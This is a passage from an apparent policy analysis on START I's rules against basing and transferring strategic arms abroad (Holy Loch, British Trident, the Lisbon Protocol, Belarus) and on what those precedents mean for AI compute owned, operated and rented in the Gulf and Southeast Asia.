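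US Secretary of State James Baker and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze began discussing the problem in New York in 1990. The deadlock ended when the United States decided to stop operating from Holy Loch for reasons unrelated to arms control. It was moving to the larger Ohio-class submarines, which did not need tenders stationed abroad. Negotiators worked out an exchange of letters in late 1990, and the letters are dated 31 July 1991, the day the treaty was signed.

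The State Department's *START Treaty Associated Documents* reproduces both letters. Baker wrote to Alexander Bessmertnykh, who had succeeded Shevardnadze, that the United States had accepted the Soviet proposal to ban basing abroad. He did not concede that Holy Loch was a base, but he promised that the United States would withdraw its ballistic missile submarines from there within five months of the treaty's entry into force and would not make a similar arrangement for such submarines in the future. Baker also confirmed the refusal to accept a treaty provision for inspections outside national territory.

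Bessmertnykh accepted these terms the same day. He said that the Soviet Union did not base strategic offensive arms abroad and had no arrangement like the one at Holy Loch, and promised that it would not create one. Neither minister defined basing. The United States could keep denying that Holy Loch had been a base, and the Soviet Union could be confident that the submarines would leave.

The promises were political commitments. At about the same time, the heads of the two delegations signed other letters, on matters such as photographs and launch canisters, and stated in them that the letters were agreements between the governments. Baker and Bessmertnykh included no such language. If the United States had returned to Holy Loch, the Soviet government could have accused it of breaking its word, but to show a treaty breach, the Soviets would have had to win the old argument about what basing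 meant.

The issue did not last long. START I entered into force in December 1994, so the deadline for withdrawal was May 1995. Hansard (1992) records that by November 1992 the British government was revoking the order that made Holy Loch a dockyard port, after an MP asked when local fishermen could start fishing there. The Americans had presumably left by then, well ahead of the deadline.

The Holy Loch episode is only weak evidence that an exchange of letters can resolve a dispute about basing. The United States gave up a site it had already decided to leave, and promised not to repeat an arrangement its new submarines did not need. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for inspection rights. Nothing indicates that Washington would have closed the site if the navy had still wanted it.

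Holy Loch shows why START I's two bomber thresholds would not have been enough to define a base. Each submarine eventually left, so a limit on the length of each visit might never have applied, and the navy could have stayed under a limit on numbers by rotating its submarines. The support stayed in place, so a rule based on whether a site regularly supplied and repaired strategic submarines would have covered Holy Loch without banning ordinary port calls. Duration and number still matter, because a few days of repairs in a foreign port do not make it a base. A duration test for rented compute would have a similar weakness if a firm could keep replacing one short contract with another.

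Even New START's fuller explanation of basing would not clearly have settled the case. If its test for bombers and ICBMs had applied to submarines, the day-to-day support in Scotland would have suggested that the submarines were based there, despite their assignment to American ports. The 1991 negotiators probably did better to name the practice and agree to end it than to look for a definition both governments could accept.

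In Hansard (1997), the defence minister John Spellar said that American nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed submarines could still visit British waters or designated berths if his department agreed beforehand. Like other vessels, they also had a right of innocent passage, the right to cross Britain's territorial waters peacefully.

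## Transfers to allies and the breakup of the Soviet Union

A ban on basing abroad restricts what a party does with its own weapons. A treaty-limited missile can still end up in another country if the party sells it to an ally, or if borders change and the missile's site becomes part of another country. American and Soviet negotiators argued about sales to allies from 1975 until two days before START I was signed. They had barely prepared for a change of borders, and the Soviet Union broke up less than five months after the signing.

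### The Soviet drafts of 1975

The SALT II draft in *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions* includes two articles that the Soviet side had proposed and the American side had not accepted. One of them, Article XIV, would have banned the parties from transferring strategic offensive arms to other states or helping them develop such arms. It specifically mentioned components, technical descriptions and blueprints.

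Britain was the obvious target of the Soviet article. Burr's *Concern About Future U.S. Reliability Influenced British Quest for Trident Missiles* explains that the United States had supplied Britain with submarine missiles since the 1960s, first Polaris and later Trident II. The article would have barred the United States from selling Britain a successor to Polaris, and might have made it hard to supply spare parts for the missiles Britain already had.

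Article XIII, on circumvention, was vaguer. Each party would have promised not to take actions that "could lead to" the agreement being weakened or circumvented, through third states or in any other way. On a literal reading, a party could have breached this unintentionally, even if no one exceeded a limit. The Soviet negotiator Semenov also attached his demand about American forward-based systems to this article.

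The American paper proposed deleting both articles and leaving the two issues for later talks, which Washington hoped to finish before the SALT I Interim Agreement expired in October 1977.

### Article XII of SALT II

The article on transfers was dropped before SALT II was signed in 1979. The article on circumvention remained, in a shorter form, as Article XII. In it, each party promises not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". It no longer mentions weakening the treaty, or actions that could lead to that result.

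European governments still worried that Moscow would use the clause against them, especially if they wanted American cruise missile technology. US Defense Secretary Harold Brown had tried to reassure them in December 1977 by telling NATO ministers that the United States had made no commitment to withhold technology from its European allies. According to the Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* (1979), American critics of the treaty had hoped that European leaders would voice their reported reservations in public, but the Guadeloupe summit in January 1979 disappointed these critics.

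In a statement to NATO in June 1979, shortly after the signing, the United States formally interpreted Article XII as only making explicit a duty that every party to a treaty already has, without adding to the specific limits. Existing cooperation with allies could therefore continue. The United States would not transfer weapons that the treaty banned it from having. Transfers of weapons that the treaty only capped, such as submarine-launched missiles, were not necessarily ruled out, and the United States would judge new cases one by one.

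The British government accepted this. In the Commons, the MP Winston Churchill, a grandson of the wartime prime minister, asked what Articles XII and XIII did prevent, if not the sale of strategic weapons to third countries. The minister, Ian Gilmour, replied that Churchill was confusing a non-circumvention clause with a no-transfer clause (Hansard, 1979). The ABM Treaty had a no-transfer clause, and the United States had successfully resisted Soviet demands for one in SALT II. On the same day another minister, Douglas Hurd, said the treaty would not interfere with nuclear cooperation between the United States and its allies (Hansard, 1979). Asked in October about the American assurances on Article XII, the government said it was satisfied (Hansard, 1979).

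Gilmour had the stronger legal argument, since the negotiators had considered a ban on transfers and dropped it. But Churchill's question was fair, because if Article XII added nothing to the rest of the treaty, it is hard to see why the Soviet side wanted it or why the allies needed reassurance. Moscow could have argued that a large enough transfer would defeat the ceiling, and the text sets no threshold for how large that would be.

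An early test case was the sale of Trident missiles to Britain. Doyle, in a thesis on the Trident sales, dates the agreement to sell the C4 missile to July 1980 and the upgrade to the larger D5, or Trident II, to March 1982. SALT II lists the C4 by name among the American missiles with multiple warheads, so the United States had agreed to sell an ally a weapon that the treaty counted. The British launchers would not have counted toward anyone's total, but four submarines with 16 tubes each make only 64 launchers, against a ceiling of 2,250 for each superpower. Because SALT II never entered into force, the two sides never had to settle whether the sale circumvented it.

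### START I and the British exemption

In the First Agreed Statement to START I (*Agreed Statements*), the parties agreed not to transfer to third states any strategic offensive arms limited by the treaty. The ban on basing abroad would not by itself have stopped the United States from giving fifty ICBMs to an ally, whose own forces could then have kept them on its territory. A compute treaty that covered only the clusters a party's firms run abroad would similarly allow chip sales to Gulf firms.

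The statement was narrower than the 1975 Soviet draft, as it covered finished arms and did not mention components or blueprints. A party that helped an ally design its own missile would not obviously have breached the statement. However, the other party might have objected under Article XVI, which barred international obligations or undertakings that conflicted with the treaty. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, "undertakings" included informal arrangements between governments.

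Neither rule applied to "patterns of cooperation" on strategic arms that already existed between a party and a third state when the treaty was signed. The only such pattern was between the United States and Britain. According to the American commentary, this exception was the only part of Article XVI that mattered, since the rest restated customary law and duties found elsewhere in the treaty. The United States still had to notify the Soviet Union of transfers made under the exception.

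Hansard (1988) records a British minister telling the House of Lords that the Soviet Union had already accepted that START did not include the British deterrent. The remaining question was how much American help to Britain this exemption would protect. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements* summarizes a formal American statement of December 1989, under which the United States would store Britain's undeployed Trident II missiles at King's Bay, Georgia, prepare them for use, and let Britain use American test ranges. American negotiators also insisted that Britain could test and deploy the missile with any number of warheads.

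START I limited the number of warheads with which the United States could test a Trident II. If Britain used American facilities to test the same missile with more warheads, the United States might learn from a test that it could not lawfully have conducted itself. In July 1990 the chief American negotiator proposed treating any ICBM or SLBM launched from American soil as an American missile, subject to all the treaty's limits. The rule would not apply to a British missile launched from a British submarine, even if American radars tracked it. The Soviet negotiator said he was satisfied, although the United States might still learn from such a launch.

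The Soviet side also tried to narrow the exemption. It first proposed limiting the protected cooperation to Trident II, then to submarine-launched missiles in general, but the United States refused both proposals. The second would have allowed a successor to Trident but stopped the United States from selling Britain a land-based ICBM or a heavy bomber.

The two governments then recorded slightly different descriptions. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1991) reproduces the statements they exchanged at the last session of the negotiations, on 29 July 1991. The American statement defined the pattern of cooperation as helping Britain maintain and modernize its independent deterrent, which "currently includes" the sale of Trident II. In the Soviet reply, the pattern "currently consists of" the provision of Trident II missiles. Unlike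 the American wording, the Soviet wording excludes other weapons, at least for the present.

The American commentary treats the Soviet wording as proof that both sides understood the pattern to mean support for an independent deterrent, not for any particular weapon. That reading is generous. The word "currently" supports it by implying that the pattern's contents could change, but the Soviet negotiators had worked for a narrower exemption and never said they accepted the broad one.

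They also warned that if the United States changed its cooperation with Britain in a way that circumvented the treaty and altered the strategic balance, the Soviet Union would consider its supreme interests in jeopardy and claim the right to withdraw, which required six months' notice. The threat to leave suggests that Moscow doubted it could prove a breach, because the exemption was so loosely worded. Both statements quoted an assurance from Hurd, by then foreign secretary, that the British force would remain a minimum one and "in no way comparable" to those of the superpowers. This gave the Soviet side a standard for judging future sales, but not a numerical limit.

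Two days later the Soviet Union confirmed that it had no similar arrangements, in a statement that the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Statements* (1991) also reproduces. The exemption applied to both parties, but only the United States could use it. Because it covered only arrangements that existed at signing, neither party could start a new one with another ally afterward.

### Soviet launchers in four countries

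Before the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, its planners had paid little attention to the borders between republics when deciding where to put strategic weapons. One of the understandings in SALT II, for example, places the missile fields at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk simply "in the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics", though both are in Ukraine. The Tyura-Tam test range is in Kazakhstan.

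Three of the new states besides Russia had strategic arms on their territory. The figures for bombers and warheads are approximate because published counts differ somewhat.

| State | ICBM launchers | Heavy bombers | Strategic warheads | Last warheads left for Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 176 in silos | About 44 | About 1,900 | June 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | 104 in silos | About 40 | About 1,400 | April 1995 |
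| Belarus | 81 road-mobile | None | About 80 | November 1996 |

Together these make about 445 launchers and bombers. The Soviet Union had declared 2,500 deployed missiles and bombers in the START I data for September 1990, so between a sixth and a fifth of the force was now outside Russia. The silos in Kazakhstan held a third of the 308 Soviet heavy ICBMs, the type that worried Washington most.

Soviet officials seem to have anticipated some of this. START I let the Soviet Union build a replacement for a heavy ICBM silo at a new location only after an accident or in "exceptional circumstances". The Soviet side explained that this phrase referred to the country's internal political situation, and ministers wrote to Washington about it in December 1990. They were presumably thinking of the silos in Kazakhstan. The provision would have helped a Soviet government move its missiles out of a restless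 republic, but it did not address what would happen if the Soviet government ceased to exist.

Russia kept control of the launch codes. If it was the only successor to the Soviet Union under START I, hundreds of its launchers were now based outside its national territory, contrary to the basing ban, even though no one had moved them. If each new state instead owned the weapons on its soil, there was no basing problem, but the world had three more nuclear powers, two of them with larger strategic arsenals than Britain, France or China.

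### The Lisbon Protocol

The United States, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine signed a protocol to START I in Lisbon on 23 May 1992. Under it, the four successor states jointly assumed the Soviet Union's obligations under the treaty. The protocol also redefined the Soviet side's "national territory" as the combined territories of the four states, so a Russian-controlled missile in Kazakhstan did not legally count as based abroad.

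This solved the immediate problem, but the definition did not narrow as the weapons left. Read literally, it would have let Russia send ICBMs back to Belarus at any time before START I expired in 2009 without breaching the basing ban. The only parties to New START were the United States and Russia, so from 2011 Belarus was a third state like any other.

In the protocol, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons as soon as possible. The protocol did not itself order the removal of the nuclear weapons on their territory, but their presidents promised in separate letters to eliminate them within START I's seven-year reduction period.

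Five governments also had to share a commission designed for two. The State Department's *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission Agreement Number 1*, which the five signed in October 1992, let any of the four successor states authorize another to represent it at a session. Belarus, for example, could leave a technical subject to the Russian delegation. The commission could meet once the United States and at least one successor state agreed on a date.

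The United States could call a special session about the conduct of any of the four successor states, and any of them could call one about the United States, but Ukraine, for example, could not call one about Russia. All five states could attend the sessions. The treaty remained an agreement between the United States and the holders of the former Soviet arsenal, who were left to settle disputes among themselves.

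All five parties had to consent to new agreements in the commission. To stop an absent government from blocking them, the rules treated silence as consent after 30 days, unless a government that had signed the agreement asked for an exception. A government that objected had to attend the next session, unless the parties settled the objection first. The State Department text also provides for a review, at any party's request, once all strategic arms have left the territory of one party, which the negotiators evidently expected to happen.

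The process took longer than hoped, mainly because the Lisbon Protocol had left Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to divide the reductions among themselves. START I required the Soviet Union to cut its deployed missiles and bombers by about 36 percent and its warheads by 42 percent. When Ukraine's parliament ratified the treaty in November 1993, it applied those percentages to the weapons in Ukraine and claimed the right to keep the rest for the time being. It also declared that Ukraine was not bound by the protocol's promise to join the NPT. Russia would not let START I enter into force on those terms.

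In January 1994 Ukraine's president agreed with the American and Russian presidents to send the warheads in Ukraine to Russia in return for security assurances, fuel for Ukrainian power reactors, and money. Ukraine's parliament then dropped its conditions, and the country joined the NPT on 5 December 1994, the day START I entered into force. By the end of 1996 Russia was the only former Soviet state with nuclear weapons.

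It is hard to say how much of this was due to START I. The treaty supplied inspectors, elimination procedures and a deadline, and without the Lisbon Protocol the inspectors would have had no clear right to enter three of the four countries. But the weapons left because Ukraine accepted compensation, and because none of the three governments could easily have operated missiles whose codes were in Moscow.

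### Russian weapons in Belarus since 2023

Russian nuclear forces returned to Belarus a generation later, with weapons that the START treaties did not limit. In March 2023 President Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons there, which are shorter-range weapons intended for a regional war. Russia had already supplied Belarus with Iskander missiles, which have a range of about 500 kilometers, and had helped it adapt Su-25 attack aircraft to carry nuclear bombs. In June Putin said the first warheads had arrived. Satellite images show construction at a depot near Asipovichy that could store them, but cannot show whether warheads are inside.

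New START was still in force, though Russia had suspended its participation that February while promising to respect the numerical limits. Even if Russia had complied fully, the treaty's ban on basing abroad would not have applied to the Iskander, which is not an ICBM, or the Su-25, which is not a heavy bomber.

Russia's deployment of the Oreshnik ballistic missile in Belarus is a closer case. Russia first fired the missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, and describes it as intermediate-range, which puts it below the 5,500-kilometer threshold for an ICBM. President Lukashenko said in December 2025 that the system had arrived in Belarus. The Russian defense ministry announced on 30 December that it was on combat duty there, five weeks before New START expired.

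The Pentagon has said that Oreshnik is based on the RS-26, which Russia reportedly flew slightly farther than 5,500 kilometers in a 2012 test. If the two were the same type for treaty purposes, the United States could have argued that Oreshnik was an ICBM and that Russia had based it illegally. But the treaty's commission was no longer meeting, so the United States had nowhere to make that case. The INF Treaty would have banned the missile in Russia as well as in Belarus, but that treaty ended in 2019.

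Moving the Oreshnik to Belarus shortens its flight to targets in western Europe, but it could already reach most of them from Russia. Moving the Iskander there makes more difference, since its 500-kilometer range covers much of Poland from western Belarus.

The NPT does not clearly forbid the arrangement either. It bars Russia from giving Belarus nuclear weapons or control over them, and Putin has said that Russia keeps control. He defended the plan by pointing out that the United States has long kept nuclear bombs for allied aircraft at bases in Europe.

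## Who owns, operates and rents AI compute in third countries

Russia says it controls the nuclear weapons it has stationed in Belarus, so the owner and the host state are both clear. A data center abroad can be harder to assign to one country, because its owner, operator and renter may be headquartered in different ones. The best-known cases in late 2026 are in the Gulf, where most of the foreign partners are American, and in Southeast Asia, where many of the users are Chinese.

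### Stargate UAE

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a capacity of 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such project outside the United States. The first part is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, which shares its name with a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank that builds data centers in the United States.

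The 5 gigawatts cited in headlines is 25 times the capacity that is close to working. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) put the cost of the 1-gigawatt cluster at $30 billion and reported that its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. In mid-November a newswire release, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), still described those 200 megawatts as "supposed to be live this year", so the campus may have had no working capacity at that point.

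G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project and is building the cluster. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, and the Emirati sovereign fund Mubadala backs it (Hancock 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*). The Emirati government could therefore hardly claim not to know what G42 was doing, even though G42 is formally an ordinary company.

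Under the plan the partners announced in 2025, OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster. Nvidia and Cisco are also partners. It is less clear whether G42, Oracle or OpenAI will own the chips, since the US government now lets all three bring them into the UAE without a license.

Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that G42's chief executive presents AI services as a possible export. Both executives are describing inference, but OpenAI and Oracle could also use the cluster for training.

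The landowner and the power supplier matter less than they would for an ordinary data center, because the Emirati government has a decisive say over both land and power. At full capacity, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*), and no supplier could deliver that without official help. After Iranian attacks on Gulf data centers in March, officials began planning to spread the later phases across the country and put some facilities underground. If they do, an agreement that listed the campus as one declared site would soon be out of date.

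### American export licenses for the Gulf

The United States controls exports of the chips these clusters use, though it doesn't host the clusters and may not own them. This gives it leverage over the Gulf projects, somewhat like the leverage it has over Britain's nuclear force by supplying Trident missiles. It has used that leverage to get commitments. According to The Straits Times, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States.

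In July 2026 Washington dropped the license requirement for a list of favored buyers in the UAE. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), these may receive advanced AI chips without a license:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and Core42, another Emirati AI company
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

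Other buyers in the UAE, including state-owned corporations not on the list, still need a license. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, intends to look favorably on applications involving MGX, another Emirati company. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Freifeld (2026) connects the change to the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran.

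The July rule's safeguards depend on who receives the chips, and it doesn't cap their number. The general American bans on particular uses and users still apply, and BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE. Companies must apply to join the list, and BIS considers their record and ability to comply. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and all the "end users" are on the list. It is unclear whether someone who rents the chips over a network counts as an end user. Cloud companies have long assumed that renting out compute is not an export, which suggests that renters don't count.

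The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. To keep them, the two must become American companies by then or apply again. Hancock reports that G42's executives have held early talks with US companies about selling a majority stake. Such a sale could change the owner's home state from the UAE to the United States without moving any chips. Similarly, the Soviet missiles in Kazakhstan stayed in their silos when the country became independent in 1991. A compute limit based on the owner's nationality would need a rule for mergers and sales.

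### Humain and Microsoft

Humain is Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42. The Public Investment Fund, the country's sovereign wealth fund, established it in May 2025, and the oil company Aramco owns 49 percent of it, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

Humain plans 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, but its recent orders are much smaller. In October 2026 it announced an expansion of up to 84 megawatts with Nvidia. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts this at about 27,000 chips, with the first due in late 2026 and more in 2027.

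The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. At Humain's ratio of chips to power, those 50 megawatts would supply about 16,000 chips. Satellites can detect a cluster of this size, but images of the building would not identify the customer.

The chain from host state to user may be longer at Humain's planned campus in Neom, a new development on the Red Sea coast. Its first customer is Nebius, an Amsterdam-based cloud company that rents compute to others, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Saudi Arabia would host the chips, a Dutch company would be the direct customer, and the company running a job on them could be from almost anywhere.

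Humain still needs American licenses, because Saudi Arabia does not have the UAE's new export status. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that Humain is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's.

Microsoft has sold cloud services from data centers in the UAE since 2019. It normally owns the chips and runs the machines itself, so the owner and operator have the same home state and only the customers vary. It is on the July list, so it can keep adding chips without a license.

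Microsoft's published plans cover the Gulf as a whole. *Microsoft announces technology framework with UAE, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia* (Combs, 2026) describes an agreement the company announced in September, and *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf* (Warner, 2026) puts its planned spending at $10 billion or more by 2030. Neither the agreement nor the spending figure shows how much AI compute Microsoft will have in the UAE. Amazon is following a similar model in Saudi Arabia, and *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) gives 2026 as the expected launch year for Amazon's cloud project there.

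### Chinese firms in Southeast Asia

The United States restricts exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, so Chinese companies have used them in other countries instead, in some cases by renting them. Nscale, a British cloud company, has about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. Tencent is to use 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. That cluster would have a Chinese user, a British supplier, an Indonesian host and chips under American export controls, so four governments would have some claim to regulate it.

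ByteDance is also building in Thailand, which this year approved an 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion) project to add servers for TikTok, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). A video service also needs many ordinary servers, so the total is a poor guide to how many AI chips ByteDance will have there.

Alibaba's connection to Malaysia is less direct. One of its subsidiaries financed Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to the Singapore cloud firm Megaspeed, according to business filings described in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Megaspeed has been suspected of helping Chinese customers get restricted chips, but it denies illegally diverting any to China. The filings do not prove that Alibaba used Speedmatrix's machines. But lenders can often negotiate access to the equipment they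 finance, and a treaty that covered only owners and operators would miss Alibaba's role.

Some chips recorded as being in Southeast Asia may be elsewhere. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China through a Southeast Asian company. The company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors say a substantial part went to China. No court has convicted the defendants. If the charge is correct, a count based on export records would have put many chips in the wrong country.

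### The legal position of remote access

American export law has treated a Chinese company that buys chips in Malaysia very differently from one that rents them there. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the company itself is elsewhere.

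In May 2025, it became uncertain whether the 2023 license requirement for the most powerful chips still applied. The Commerce Department had moved the requirement into a broader measure, the diffusion rule, and then stopped enforcing that rule's new requirements. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied. The guidance did little about chips that had already arrived, because it allowed genuine data center operators to keep using them until further notice.

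A single unnamed industry source, quoted in *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone to Chinese companies outside China during the year of uncertainty. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) suggests that these purchases could explain a 366 percent rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia, though smuggling or ordinary demand could also have contributed.

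Renting compute has been legally more secure. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a legal commentary, explains that cloud companies have assumed for nearly twenty years that providing computing power is not an export. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief, concludes that American controls do not clearly cover rented compute.

According to Senator McCormick's office (2025), the Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require a license before a Chinese firm could rent a cluster of controlled chips in a third country. The department would first have to find a risk to national security. The bill's sponsors define remote access as the use of controlled American items through cloud services by persons from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it was still pending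 in the Senate in mid-November. IAPS argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for advanced chips and servers going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Yicai Global, overseas data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to China also need a license. The department presumably relies on its existing power over the chips, since a bill that would clearly give it power over cloud services has not become law. Nvidia told partners such as Dell that it would temporarily stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries.

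The effects give some idea of how much Chinese developers depended on offshore compute. The AI company Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and its competitor Moonshot warned that the gap between major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, which cannot yet meet demand.

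### How much compute is where

A treaty that limited compute by location would need a count of the chips in each country, and the available counts are poor. Epoch AI could match most of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but few to a building. A breakdown by host country based on its work would therefore omit most of the chips and overstate the share in countries with very large sites. A breakdown by the owner's nationality would be more complete, but it could count Nscale's chips in Indonesia as British even while Tencent was using them.

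National figures are also imperfect measures of AI compute. Saudi Arabia's official total for working data center capacity was 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 megawatts in 2021. That total covers all data centers, including those without AI chips.

Humain's expansion gives a rough ratio for estimating the number of chips from power capacity. If 84 megawatts supply 27,000 chips, each chip needs about 3.1 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. The table applies this ratio to the main Gulf figures.

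| Capacity | Status | Power | Approximate chips | Compared with today's 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Saudi data centers | Working, early 2026 | 467 MW | At most 150,000 | 0.7% |
| Stargate UAE, first part | Due in 2026 | 200 MW | 64,000 | 0.3% |
| Stargate UAE, complete | Under construction | 1 GW | 320,000 | 1.6% |
| Humain's target for 2030 | Planned | 1.9 GW | 610,000 | 3% |
| The whole UAE campus | Planned | 5 GW | 1.6 million | 8% |

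These are crude estimates. Older chips use less power, so the ceiling for Saudi Arabia could be perhaps twice as high. Newer chips each do more work, so a simple count understates the computing capacity of the planned sites, though the world total will also have grown by the time they are finished. Still, the Gulf probably has only a small share of the world's AI compute today. A treaty signed soon would mostly regulate plans there, while in Southeast Asia it would have to deal with chips already in use. If Chinese subsidiaries did buy 300,000 chips in the year before the May guidance, they acquired almost as many as the finished Stargate UAE would have.

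### Why firms build and rent abroad

The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) describes how Saudi Arabia and the UAE promote themselves to AI developers as reliable sources of land and plentiful electricity. But plentiful fuel does not guarantee a connection to the grid. In November Humain signed for two loans from a state infrastructure fund. The smaller, up to $293 million, pays for chips using about 25 megawatts. The larger, up to $373 million, pays for substations and power lines for up to 1 gigawatt. Nexithon Technologies interprets this as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips.

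Investment also attracts firms. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds in the region are discussing a role in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, while OpenAI is also signing agreements with Abu Dhabi's government and energy companies. Humain is more explicit about what it expects in return for investment. It is preparing a venture fund of at least $10 billion that will invest only in companies that promise to use Saudi data centers for part of their computing or to employ people in the country. Some companies may therefore put compute in Saudi Arabia mainly because their investor requires it.

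Speed and local demand also influence data center construction in third countries. The Saudi firm DataVolt is trying to shorten the development time of a $1 billion data center in Neom (Martin, 2026, *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*). In Southeast Asia, Chinese internet companies also have local customers to serve, particularly in online shopping, and government policies there encouraged the construction boom.

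For Chinese developers, though, export rules are probably the main reason to train models abroad. An American company that had to bring its compute home from Abu Dhabi would lose cheap power or an investor's goodwill, but it could buy the same chips for a site in Texas. A Chinese company ordered home from Malaysia could not legally get the same chips in China without an American license. A treaty limit on location would therefore hurt Chinese firms much more than American ones, and Chinese negotiators would probably ask for something in return.

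The table lists the main cases. Where public accounts leave a role open, it gives the most likely answer and marks it as such.

| Case | Owner of the chips | Operator | User | Host state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | Unclear; G42 leads the project | OpenAI and Oracle (US) | Emirati agencies and firms, possibly foreign customers | UAE |
| Microsoft's UAE data centers | Microsoft (US) | Microsoft | Its cloud customers | UAE |
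| Humain's 50 MW for a US customer | Probably Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Probably Humain | Unnamed American company | Saudi Arabia |
| Humain's Neom campus | Humain or Nebius (Netherlands) | Humain or Nebius | Probably Nebius's customers | Saudi Arabia |
| Tencent's chips in Indonesia | Probably Nscale (UK) | Probably Nscale | Tencent (China) | Indonesia |
| TikTok servers in Thailand | Probably ByteDance (China) | Probably ByteDance | ByteDance | Thailand |

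## Whether the reasons for keeping launchers at home apply to compute

The American commentary on START I, available on the Federation of American Scientists website, explains what the ban on basing abroad covered but gives no reason for it. Readers have to infer the reasons from neighboring provisions and the two governments' disputes.

There are five plausible reasons for keeping strategic launchers at home. A missile close to its target leaves less warning time (proximity). Launchers are easier to count on known territory (counting). A limit on launchers fails if a party can avoid it by moving them to another country (circumvention). A host state might take control of the launchers on its territory (custody), and the host state also becomes a target (entanglement).

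Of the reasons for keeping launchers at home, preventing circumvention applies to compute at least as strongly as it did to launchers. Avoiding entanglement also applies, but concerns about proximity hardly do. The need for counting applies to large data centers but much less to rented computing time. Custody is a bigger worry with model weights than with missiles, though owners can deal with much of it without a treaty.

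### Proximity

An ICBM takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia. A ballistic missile fired from a neighboring country can arrive in roughly ten minutes, which leaves leaders little time to work out whether a warning is real. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* describes a Soviet package from the mid-1980s that would have defined strategic weapons as all nuclear systems able to strike the other side's territory, including American Pershing II missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles.

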